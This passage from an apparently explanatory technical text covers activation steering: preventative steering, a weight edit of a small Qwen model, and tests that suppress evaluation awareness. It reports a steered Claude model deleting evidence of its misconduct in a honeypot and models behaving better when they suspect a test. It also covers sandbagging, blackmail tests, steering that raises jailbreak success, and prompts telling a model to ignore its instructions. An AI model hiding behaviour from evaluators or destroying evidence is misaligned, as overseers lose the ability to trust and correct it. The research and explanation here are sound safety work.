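of its former size after rescaling. For $r = 0.25$ that is 97%, for $r = 1$ it is 71%, and for $r = 4$ it is 24%. At that last strength, the layers receive mostly "pleasant" and rather little about the hotel.

The size of the push depends on both $\alpha$ and the length of $v$, which differs between vectors and between layers. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic therefore gave the strength as a fraction of the average activation length at the middle layer. It used 0.25, roughly the highest strength before strange outputs became noticeable. A push of that size turns a typical activation by only about 14 degrees, but the effect can build up over many tokens. Anthropic's published experiments on Sonnet 4.5 steered at every token, so each steered word became part of the text the model continued from.

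Steering can be limited to some of the tokens. Turner and colleagues added their short row of vectors at the start of the prompt, so attention could carry the change to later tokens. Panickssery and colleagues steered every position after the user's prompt, which changes how the model answers the question without changing how it processes it.

### Steering during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can give a model unwanted traits, for example when the training data contains many flattering or careless answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two ways to counter this with a persona vector. One subtracts the trait's vector whenever the finished model runs. The other, preventative steering, adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

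Simple arithmetic shows why the second method can work. Suppose a model's activations reach 1 along the direction for sycophancy, and the training examples fit best when they reach 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the activations reach 5, which makes the model sycophantic. If developers add a vector of length 4 during training, the activations already reach 5, so training doesn't need to change the weights along this direction. When the developers remove the vector afterward, the activations drop back to 1. With a vector of length 3, training still adds the missing 1, and the model ends at 2. With a vector of length 6, training lowers the activations by 2, and the model ends at −1, less sycophantic than it began.

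In a real model the trait does not lie exactly along one direction, and training may change the weights to produce it in some other way. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, tested the method on two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using training data that brought out evil, sycophancy or hallucination. Preventative steering left the models with much less of the trait than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, with little or no drop in scores on a broad test of knowledge. Subtracting the vector after fine-tuning also reduced the trait, but subtracting a large multiple of it lowered the knowledge scores. Preventative steering requires developers to know which trait to expect, because they need its vector before training starts.

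Preventative steering and latent adversarial training both push a model's activations in a harmful direction during training, but they train on different answers. In preventative steering, the examples may show the bad trait, and the vector supplies it so that the weights have less need to learn it. Latent adversarial training teaches the model to give good answers despite the push.

### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

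Changing a model's weights can also have exactly the same effect as steering its activations. In November 2026, a much-discussed experiment turned out to be an example of this.

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small open model from Alibaba that often gets stuck repeating the same few lines of reasoning. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen's mathematics without any gradient-based training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. They presented this as a language model reasoning about another network's weights.

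Barry (2026) reconstructed the procedure in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*. The first half uses the familiar difference in means. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. The difference between the mean activations for the two versions at one layer of Qwen, rescaled to length 1, gave a "loop direction" $u$.

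The second half puts this direction into the weights. Inside each MLP, a token has 3,584 intermediate numbers $m_j$. The MLP's last matrix has one column $w_j$ for each of them, and the output that goes into the residual stream is the weighted sum

$$\text{MLP} = \sum_j m_j w_j.$$

A column that points partly along $u$ pushes the model towards looping whenever its $m_j$ is positive. Astra changed selected columns by

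$$w_j \rightarrow w_j - \alpha\,(u\cdot w_j)\,u.$$

Put the new columns into the sum, and the residual stream after the MLP becomes

$$h' = h - \alpha\Big[\sum_{j \in S} m_j\,(u\cdot w_j)\Big]u$$

where $h$ is what it would have been without the edit and $S$ is the set of edited columns. This is addition along a fixed direction. Only the strength varies: the bracket measures how much the edited columns are pushing towards looping at this particular token. If every column is in $S$ and $\alpha = 1$, the edit is the removal formula, applied to the MLP's output instead of the whole activation.

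Astra's final choice was $\alpha = 6$. If the edited columns would have contributed 0.5 along $u$, the edit subtracts 3 and leaves −2.5, a strong push out of the loop. If they would have contributed 0.01, they now contribute −0.05, and productive reasoning continues almost undisturbed. The effect resembles conditional steering, except that its strength varies continuously instead of switching on or off. For this reason, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) identified the edit as a special case of context-dependent activation steering in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*.

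Astra's own trials on practice problems, which Barry took from the published logs, show what the direction and the strength each contributed:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| All columns, $\alpha = 1$ | 33% |
| All columns, $\alpha = 2$ | 43% |
| All columns, $\alpha = 3$ | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, $\alpha = 6$ | 55% |

The random direction matters most here because it rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have stopped the model looping. Astra found $u$ in 15 minutes but took about eight hours to choose the columns and the strength. Barry replaced that search with an optimisation that looks for small changes that push looping tokens away from $u$ and barely affect productive ones. The optimisation took a couple of runs of about a minute each. The resulting edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's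 and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's in the same test.

Astra's texts did make some difference. Wang and colleagues found that its short artificial examples gave a substantially more effective direction than Qwen's own output. In Barry's tests, a direction from Qwen's own reasoning scored 47.8%, about four points less than the direction from Astra's examples. Closely matched pairs seem to help here, as they do elsewhere in steering.

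In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned a tiny share of Qwen's weights with ordinary gradients. The changes were concentrated on inputs that hardly vary from token to token, so the edit adds nearly the same vector every time. Syed matched the edit's accuracy with a simpler method, adding three fixed vectors to the residual stream and leaving the weights unchanged. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, Syed's full-strength edit scored 39.5% and Astra's scored 6.7%. At 32,768 tokens, Syed's scored about 46% and Astra's 52.1%, while combining Astra's with a half-strength version of Syed's scored 62.2%.

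Astra's edits did not teach Qwen any mathematics. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent re-run in which the unedited model scored 44–52% with its long-form "thinking" mode off, the default. On a small Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. The claim about reading weights also needs narrowing. Astra inspected raw numbers in some of Takehi and colleagues' other experiments, but for Qwen it wrote Python programs, as Honnibal (2026) objects in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*. The Qwen result is good evidence that steering can remove a specific fault and that an AI system can now carry out the whole procedure alone.

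### Making a model less aware of a test

Developers' best-documented use of steering is in safety testing. Recent models often detect that a scenario is artificial, and their output sometimes mentions this. This *evaluation awareness* might cause a model to behave well during a test, in which case its good score is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. To check for this, researchers find directions related to evaluation awareness, steer the model away from them, and see whether its behaviour gets worse.

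Anthropic applied steering vectors to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Four of the vectors came from contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" against "The following is a real scenario". Ten more came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many candidate concepts, each with its own direction. Anthropic picked concepts with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". It then steered against one vector at a time, at every token.

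| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

A honeypot is a scenario that gives the model a tempting chance to misbehave. In one honeypot, the model learns from company emails that a scan will soon uncover its misconduct, and that it could delete the evidence without leaving a log. The model refused emphatically without steering, but when steering suppressed a vector for "testing", it did its routine work and then deleted the evidence.

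Steering against any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often in the honeypots. Ten random directions from the sparse autoencoder also did this to some extent, but none produced any misaligned actions. This makes the 8–9% misalignment rate hard to attribute to general disruption. However, that rate is the highest among many vectors, and a vector that scored 1% changed the outcome of just one prompt. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends *partly* on evaluation awareness. That seems about right, since the model still did no worse than its predecessor under suppression and did not misbehave at all in the financial crimes test.

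An earlier training snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the suppression, in some cases misbehaving more often than Sonnet 4. The later stages of training therefore seem to have improved the model in ways that do not depend on it recognizing when it is being tested. Anthropic also ran longer audits in which another model played the user and invented scenarios. In these audits, suppression mainly made Sonnet 4.5 more willing to go along with harmful instructions, and did not reveal that the model had a hidden goal.

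It is less clear what the vectors suppressed. A direction for "this is fiction" might also encode some of the model's ethical caution, in which case subtracting it would cause misbehaviour whatever the model believed about the test. Anthropic thought this unlikely, since its prompts mention neither good nor bad conduct, but could not rule it out. Steering may also have weakened the model's reasoning, since the model deleted the files without the deliberation that usually comes before such an act.

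In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, presents the experiment as a success for very simple methods. In his account, one subtraction between two prompts achieved what years of ambitious reverse-engineering had not. The method was simple, but the results were more mixed than he suggests. One of the two vectors with the broadest effects in the audits came from a sparse autoencoder, and the effect of suppression varied by test.

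### Weaker effects and newer models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5, which it had never trained on honeypot-like prompts, and found smaller effects. Suppression again made the model mention tests less often. Misaligned behaviour in the audits rose modestly, but random directions had a similar, weaker effect, so some of the rise came from steering itself. Results on research sabotage and on a test of framing others for crimes did not change. Some of the vectors slightly increased blackmail, but none of the random ones did. On tests of sycophancy and of helping to deceive a user, several vectors worsened the model's behaviour, some improved it, and random directions sometimes had equally large effects.

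The same card also addresses the concern that a model might hide dangerous knowledge by underperforming on purpose. Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness and refusal while the model answered questions about practical biology. The scores did not change significantly, which is mild evidence against the idea that the model was hiding knowledge.

Experiments outside Anthropic give more reasons for caution about this kind of test. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* subtracted 0.6 times an evaluation vector at selected layers. Mentions of a test fell only from 14% to 11%, while refusals fell from 31% to 23%. Intervening on individual neurons suppressed the mentions far more at a similar refusal rate. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* found that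 steering a 20-billion-parameter open model towards sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming. In both cases the supposedly separate concepts seem to overlap, which makes it harder to say why behaviour changed.

Prompting sometimes works better than steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that outputs a marker more often when its prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model in the system prompt that it was not being evaluated brought the marker close to zero, and no steering vector did as well. Telling it that it was in deployment worked much less well, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Several contrast pairs in this literature set "deployed" against "tested" and may have the same ambiguity.

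A model might notice that it is being steered. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best model detected up to 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from its fine-tuning, with no false alarms on unsteered text. The models needed this special training to detect steering, and it did not help them resist. On a test of factual questions, they became easier to steer. Still, developers cannot assume that a future model will mistake a steered test for ordinary use.

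Evaluation awareness has become more common. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and its card for Claude Mythos 5 describes awareness that the model does not always put into words. Anthropic had an AI investigator read the internal states of its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, during audits. In 43% of transcripts, the readings linked a belief about testing to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by cheema, gives these figures and argues that the card barely estimates the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. The 43% cannot be compared with the 8–9% for Sonnet 4.5, because it comes from reading activations and the earlier figure came from changing them. The higher share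 for Mythos 5.2 could mean that the model behaves worse when it does not suspect a test, or that its behaviour hardly changes.

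## How reliably steering changes behaviour

A steering vector can shift a model's behaviour on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on many individual inputs. It can work on prompts similar to its contrast pairs and fail on others. It can also produce the intended behaviour while making the rest of the answer worse. Early papers mostly reported averages on inputs that resembled the contrast pairs, and those averages were good. The results looked worse once researchers examined individual inputs, changed the prompts and checked for side effects.

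### Averages and individual inputs

The first study to measure how much the effect varies from input to input came from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They applied Panickssery and colleagues' method to 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about personality traits, in two chat models, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5. For each question they measured how strongly the model leaned towards the answer that shows the behaviour:

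$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

Here $y_+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour, $y_-$ is the other answer, and a logit is the score the model gives a token before converting its scores into probabilities. Tan and colleagues repeated the measurement at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the slope steerability. It is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it pushes the model in the opposite direction.

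The invented numbers below show how an average can mislead.

| | $m$ at strength −1 | $m$ at strength 0 | $m$ at strength 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Question 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Question 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | −0.33 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

The vector does the opposite of what it should on question 3, which the steadily rising average doesn't show. In several of the 40 real datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the inputs. The effect varied widely between inputs even in datasets where steering worked well, such as one on corrigibility. In other datasets, such as one on preferring immediate rewards, the inputs fell into two widely separated clusters. Steering hardly changed some behaviours.

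Steerability measures how much steering shifts the model's preference between the two options, and this shift may not change the model's answer. If $m$ rises from −6 to −4, the probability of the target answer (counting only the two options) goes from 0.2% to 1.8%, and the model still almost never picks it. So a vector with a large positive slope may change few answers, and one with a negative slope may do little visible harm.

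The preference described earlier for particular answer letters accounts for part of the variation. It remained even though Tan and colleagues shuffled the letters when they built the vectors.

Some simple arithmetic makes the overall pattern less surprising. As before, let $v$ be the average of the pair differences $d_i$. Suppose that the effect of steering on question $i$ is proportional to $v \cdot d_i$, meaning that the vector helps as far as it points the way that this question needs. The average effect over the training pairs is then

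$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v\cdot d_i = v\cdot v = |v|^2,$$

which can never be negative. On this assumption, a difference in means always appears to work on average on its own training pairs, however much the pairs disagree. Say that 70% of the pairs differ by (4, 0) and 30% by (−4, 1). The vector is (1.6, 0.3), the average effect is a healthy 2.65, and the effect on the 30% is −6.1.

Braun and colleagues found similar results when they compared seven types of prompt for producing steering vectors. No type was clearly better than the rest. All seven produced vectors with a positive effect on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of the desired one, so a positive average is weak evidence that a vector is reliable.

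### Predicting which behaviours will steer

In the example with two kinds of pair, the problem came from pairs that point against the average. Directional agreement, the measure from the earlier worked example, should therefore predict how reliable steering is. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on 36 datasets with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and found that steering was more reliable on datasets with higher agreement.

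The second predictor in the thesis is based on how far each recorded activation extends along the steering vector. Steering tends to work when the activations from the two sides of the contrast form separate clusters along that line, and tends not to when the clusters overlap. Both checks use activations the developer has already recorded, so they need almost no extra computation.

Rewording the prompts is unlikely to make steering work for a behaviour that fails these checks, because the vectors from the seven types of prompt tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Braun concludes that the model does not represent some behaviours along anything close to a single line, so no single vector can capture them. That would explain the results, but they are correlations from one model released in 2023.

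Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, asks whether the concept is present at a layer in a form that the model's output can use. The test is the logit lens, which multiplies a middle layer's activation by the unembedding matrix as if that layer were the last. For $N$ prompts with known one-token answers $t_i$,

$$A_{\text{lin}}(l) = \text{share of prompts for which the top-scoring token at layer } l \text{ is } t_i.$$

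This requires no training. For comparison, Billa also trains a small neural network to adjust the activation before the unembedding and calls the resulting accuracy $A_{\text{mlp}}$. The two numbers together sort failures by cause:

| $A_{\text{mlp}}$ | $A_{\text{lin}}$ | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The layer does not yet represent the concept, so no steering method will work there |
| High | Low | The concept is present, but the output cannot read it directly; difference in means fails, and a more complex method might work |
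| High | High | Difference in means should work |

For simple sums in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the small network recovers 88% of the answers at layer 18, while the logit lens recovers none. By layer 23, the network recovers 89% and the logit lens 69%. The model's activations seem to contain the answer well before it is in a form that a simple vector can steer.

Billa steered the same model from London towards Paris. At layer 22, the prompt "Big Ben is located in" continued with "the heart of Paris, France". At layer 13, the middle layer that people often choose by default, the vector had no effect. An ordinary linear probe did not help identify the right layer. It classified the concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect, which shows that a direction can measure a concept without being able to change it.

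Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the peak value of $A_{\text{lin}}$ predicted how far steering could raise the target's probability. The rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Billa suggests skipping difference in means if the peak is below 0.05.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because many of the concepts have an $A_{\text{lin}}$ near zero and do not steer. Without the concepts below 0.1, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, though it stays above 0.8 in three others. A first comparison across five looser families of tasks, which differed in format and number of answers, gave a correlation of only 0.18. Choosing the layer by $A_{\text{lin}}$ also gave a nearly useless one for geography. The measure overestimated how well gender would steer, too, as steering barely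 raised the probability of "she". Billa attributes this to a starting probability of about 0.4, but that seems to leave plenty of room for an increase.

All of these concepts have one-word answers, whereas safety researchers mostly care about behaviours that span many sentences. Panickssery and colleagues got their best results for such behaviours around the middle layers, and Billa's own small test on refusal also succeeded around those layers. The rule about late layers therefore probably holds for facts but not for behaviours in general.

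### New prompts and other models

A steering vector that works in the laboratory will be used with system prompts and users that its makers did not foresee. Tan and colleagues simulated this by adding instructions to show more or less of the behaviour, either in the system prompt or before the user's question. They then applied vectors built without those instructions.

Most vectors that worked on the original prompts also worked on the changed ones. The rank correlation between steerability on the two sets of prompts was 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5. On average, though, steering was weaker on the changed prompts, and for several concepts it failed even though the changes were reasonable. Vectors carried over somewhat better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem because people mostly use steering to make a model do something it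 normally doesn't.

The same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, so Tan and colleagues see steerability as mostly a property of the dataset. Billa's results support this view, since $A_{\text{lin}}$ measured in one model predicted steering in another nearly as well as in the same model. If so, a developer could test a concept on a small model first.

Other methods that act on a model's internals have transferred much less well from one model to another. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three such methods, none of which uses contrast pairs, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DoLa favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last, which is supposed to make answers more factual. Function vectors and task vectors are meant to capture a task, such as translating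 words into French, from a few worked examples, so that one vector can replace those examples in the prompt.

The original DoLa paper tested only the first Llama models, but Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on ten models. On one measure of truthfulness, it improved two, including the original Llama (from 26% to 32%), left five unchanged and made three worse. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2, accuracy fell from 44% to 39%. The effectiveness of function vectors and task vectors also varied widely between models, and in some models these vectors never helped, even after a search over layers and strengths.

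This result shows that success in one or two model families is weak evidence that a method will work in others. It does not show that contrast-pair vectors are equally unreliable, but most of the evidence on them comes from a handful of open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

For many purposes the obvious alternative to a steering vector is a sentence in the prompt. The AxBench benchmark exists to make this comparison. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, took 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and had each method work the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then gave every answer three marks from 0 to 2: $c$ for the presence of the concept, $i$ for following the instruction and $f$ for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

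$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

An answer with marks of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. The score is zero if any of the three marks is zero, as when a fluent answer leaves out the concept or an answer repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" without addressing the question.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to the activations at several layers) | 0.741 |
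| Full fine-tuning (2-billion-parameter model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA (a small trained add-on to the weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained for detection and steering together) | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder direction | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.105 |
| Linear probe direction | 0.098 |

Prompting clearly outperformed the steering methods, even though the steering methods had an advantage. For each concept, 14 steering strengths were tested on half of the instructions and the best one was used on the other half, while only one prompt was tried. Steering scores also depended heavily on the layer. Difference in means scored 0.32 at layer 20 of the larger model and 0.16 at layer 31.

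The lowest-scoring methods in the table may be even less effective than they appear. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that Llama, Qwen and Gemma models score about 0.16 on AxBench without steering. If the same is true of the models originally tested, steering with sparse autoencoder directions did not improve their scores, and difference in means improved them only a little.

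AxBench also tested detection. The linear probe and difference in means were among the best methods for this, but the probe's direction ranked near the bottom for steering.

Many of AxBench's concepts are topics or kinds of words, which are easy to ask for in a prompt, and this favours prompting. It is less clear how to write a fair prompt that makes a model stop suspecting a test, since telling it the situation is real may itself arouse suspicion. The benchmark therefore settles whether prompting or steering works better for requests like "mention apple trees", but not for some of the uses safety researchers have in mind.

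### What optimised vectors changed

Much of the gap between steering and prompting came from how people computed the vectors. Wu and colleagues' RePS objective, described earlier, narrowed it considerably. In the smaller Gemma 2, steering with RePS scored higher than prompting at one of the two layers, 0.76 against 0.70. In the newer Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, prompting still scored higher, 1.55 against 1.27.

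Steering worked better than prompting in a test where the model had to keep to a rule and the user asked it to ignore its instructions. Larger models follow instructions better, so they also obeyed the user more readily. In the 27-billion-parameter model, a RePS vector scored 0.73, while a rule in the system prompt scored 0.28, or 0.14 when it came after the user's message. Steering has an advantage here because the user has no way to switch off a vector. Without such attacks, prompting was still the better way to suppress a concept.

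Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, train the steering strength $\alpha$ together with the direction $v$, instead of searching for a good strength afterwards. They steer only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, and rely on attention to carry the change to the answer.

| AxBench score | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Qwen 2.5, 32 billion |
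|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.70 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Vector at every token | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.10 |

On this benchmark, the best vectors now roughly match a good prompt, but they have lost some of steering's appeal. Computing a difference in means takes minutes and requires only two sets of texts. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) lists the drawbacks of optimised vectors as more complex training, more settings to tune and harder interpretation.

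### Damage to the rest of the answer

AxBench's questions are easy, so a model can lose a lot of ability before its score drops. Bao and colleagues therefore tested the models on school arithmetic while steering their answers toward unrelated concepts.

| Arithmetic accuracy | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Qwen 2.5, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93% | 97% |
| Prompting | 89% | 93% |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 67% | 79% |
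| Vector at every token | 4% | 7% |

Some loss is inevitable when a model has to mention the Golden Gate Bridge while doing arithmetic, and even the prompt lowered the score by four points. But vectors that scored well on AxBench made these models almost useless at arithmetic when applied to every token. Multi-step reasoning suffers the most, presumably because each disturbed step affects the next. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the same full-length vector lowered Qwen's score from 74% to 39%, a large drop but less severe than the one in arithmetic.

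Steering fewer tokens better preserves the model's abilities but makes steering somewhat less robust. When prompts told the models to avoid the concept, applying vectors at every token was the most robust method and plain prompting was the least robust. Halving the strength of the vectors applied at every token did not remove this trade-off.

With every method on AxBench, models followed instructions less well as steering strength increased. The usable range of strengths can be narrow. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) optimised vectors to make two Llama 3.1 models seek or avoid a relationship with the user. It tried strengths from −20 to 20 and found that only the range from −2 to 2 was stable.

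Benchmarks can hide this damage because they usually report one combined score for each method at its best steering strength. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* re-scored AxBench with a minimum mark for fluency and instruction-following. A minimum of 1.0 out of 2 changed the scores little, but they fell sharply when the minimum was above 1.2. The methods with the strongest steering effects lost the most, because part of their lead had come from answers that were noticeably less fluent or followed instructions less well.

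### Effects on safety behaviour

A steering vector for an unrelated behaviour can also change how a model responds to dangerous requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for a range of behaviours with Panickssery and colleagues' method, then tried to jailbreak the steered models. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised the attack success rate (the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed) by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%. The increase was largest for simple attacks that wrap the request in a fixed template.

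Li and colleagues explain this by an overlap with refusal. Let $r$ be a vector of length 1 along which the model represents refusal. Because of the interference described earlier, steering along $v$ also unintentionally changes the activation along $r$ unless the two vectors are at right angles. If the steering vector added has length 10 and the cosine of the angle between $v$ and $r$ is −0.3, the activation's component along $r$ falls by 3, which weakens refusal.

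A natural remedy is to subtract the overlap and steer with $v - (v\cdot r)\,r$. According to *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, this reduces the disturbance but does not fully restore the model's original safety. Refusal may involve more than one direction, or the vector may affect it indirectly through later layers. The effects were larger in larger models, and the steered models also refused more harmless requests.

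A developer who adds a vector for friendliness or brevity therefore has to repeat the safety tests on the steered model, because the results for the original model no longer apply.

### Self-reports and actions

Researchers often check a steered model by asking it about itself. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* that this can be badly misleading. They applied the same vectors to four open models during questionnaires about risk and, separately, during tasks that involved taking risks, with random vectors as a control.

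The questionnaires asked the models about their willingness to take risks, and the tasks tested whether they took them. A vector's effect on each depended on where the vector came from. Vectors from descriptions of character, such as a risk-loving person or a general personality profile, beat the control in 31 of 40 comparisons on the questionnaires and in none of 40 on the tasks. Vectors from the model's own earlier choices changed behaviour on the tasks in all 16 comparisons, usually by a very large margin, but did not change the questionnaire answers.

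Only vectors from direct instructions for the task changed both, and only weakly. Much of that effect came from wording. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed directions for surface cues, mostly words about quantities, the instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour.

The vectors that changed models' self-reports were nearly orthogonal to those that changed their behaviour, so the two could be combined freely. Adding one of each shifted self-reports and behaviour in the same direction in 91% of cases. Flipping the sign of the self-report vector shifted them in opposite directions in 77% of cases, producing models that described themselves as cautious while gambling, or as risk-seeking while acting cautiously.

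The study covers only one trait, and for others, what the model says may be more closely connected to what it does. Still, the result is a good reason to judge a steering vector by the model's behaviour. It is also a reason to doubt contrast pairs made of character descriptions, since the resulting vector may capture little more than how the model talks about a trait.

Models can sometimes report that they are being steered, even without the special training used in *Steering Awareness*. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named an injected concept in only about a fifth of trials, even at the best layer and strength. Newer models may do better.

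### Does a direction have one meaning?

Failures on single inputs, overlaps with refusal and differences between what a model says and what it does all cast doubt on the idea that a direction represents a concept. Hewitt (November 2026) argued against this idea directly in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The paper's two experiments test Olah's two requirements, that more of a concept means a longer vector and that two concepts together give the sum of their vectors.

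The first experiment used gradient descent to find one direction $v$ and four strengths such that

$$\alpha_1 v \rightarrow \text{task 1}, \quad \alpha_2 v \rightarrow \text{task 2}, \quad \alpha_3 v \rightarrow \text{task 3}, \quad \alpha_4 v \rightarrow \text{task 4}.$$

The vector steered the model towards a different task at each strength, and only that task. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. Increasing the strength changed the behaviour, rather than producing more of it as we would expect if strength measured how much of a concept is present.

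In the second experiment, $v_1$ steered the model towards one task and $v_2$ towards another, but their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task and towards neither of the original two.

As the strength $\alpha$ grows, the activation $h + \alpha v$ moves along a straight line. Because the later layers are nonlinear, different stretches of that line can trigger different behaviours. In a space with thousands of dimensions, gradient descent has much freedom to find a line that passes through four suitable regions.

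That freedom also leads to the main objection. Hewitt's vectors were optimised to have exactly this odd property, so they may be poor evidence of which directions a model uses when it processes ordinary text. A difference-in-means vector is at least computed from activations that real texts produced.

Hewitt anticipates the objection that optimised vectors are unnatural, and disagrees. Optimised vectors generally steer better than differences in means and damage the text less, so Hewitt finds it strange to single them out as unnatural. An average of activations in a high-dimensional space is an odd object too. Hewitt allows that a precise definition of "natural" may exist, but thinks anyone who considers the distinction crucial should provide one and show that it excludes the counterexamples.

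The reply is a fair challenge, but optimising a vector for one task still differs from optimising it to do four unrelated things. The experiments prove that a direction can have several meanings, but they do not show how often this happens to vectors that people compute for ordinary purposes. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear, and there is good evidence of linear structure in large models. Billa cites 2026 work in which Anthropic researchers found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the expected effects on behaviour.

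Different steering vectors can also have almost the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that adding an orthogonal perturbation to a steering vector barely changed its effect, across several models and traits. This may happen because the later layers barely respond to some directions. If $v$ is a steering vector for honesty and $n$ is one of those directions, $v$ and $v + n$ steer about equally well, and we can't tell from the model's behaviour which of them is "the" direction for honesty. So the fact that a vector works doesn't prove that it shows how the model represents the concept.

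Developers can still use steering vectors, but these problems limit how far they can extrapolate from a test. Hewitt advises them to expect that the network may respond to any intervention in a complicated way, and to put their effort into strong evaluations. A vector that is harmless at strength 2 may have new effects at strength 4. A developer who has separately tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy and another meant to reduce evaluation awareness still has to test the two together.

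## How latent adversarial training works

Latent adversarial training is a variant of adversarial training, a long-established way of making image classifiers more robust. In adversarial training, an optimisation procedure changes each training image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, and the classifier then trains on the changed images with the correct labels. The equivalent for a language model is to search for prompts that make it misbehave and train it to respond well to them. This search is slow, and the training only helps with problems for which the search finds a prompt. Latent adversarial training searches through the model's activations instead of through prompts.

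### The difficulty with prompts

For images, the procedure follows the gradient, which gives the effect of a slight change to each pixel on the classifier's error. Words can't change slightly, so someone attacking a prompt has to choose among whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker adding a 20-token suffix to a harmful request has about $10^{90}$ suffixes to choose from.

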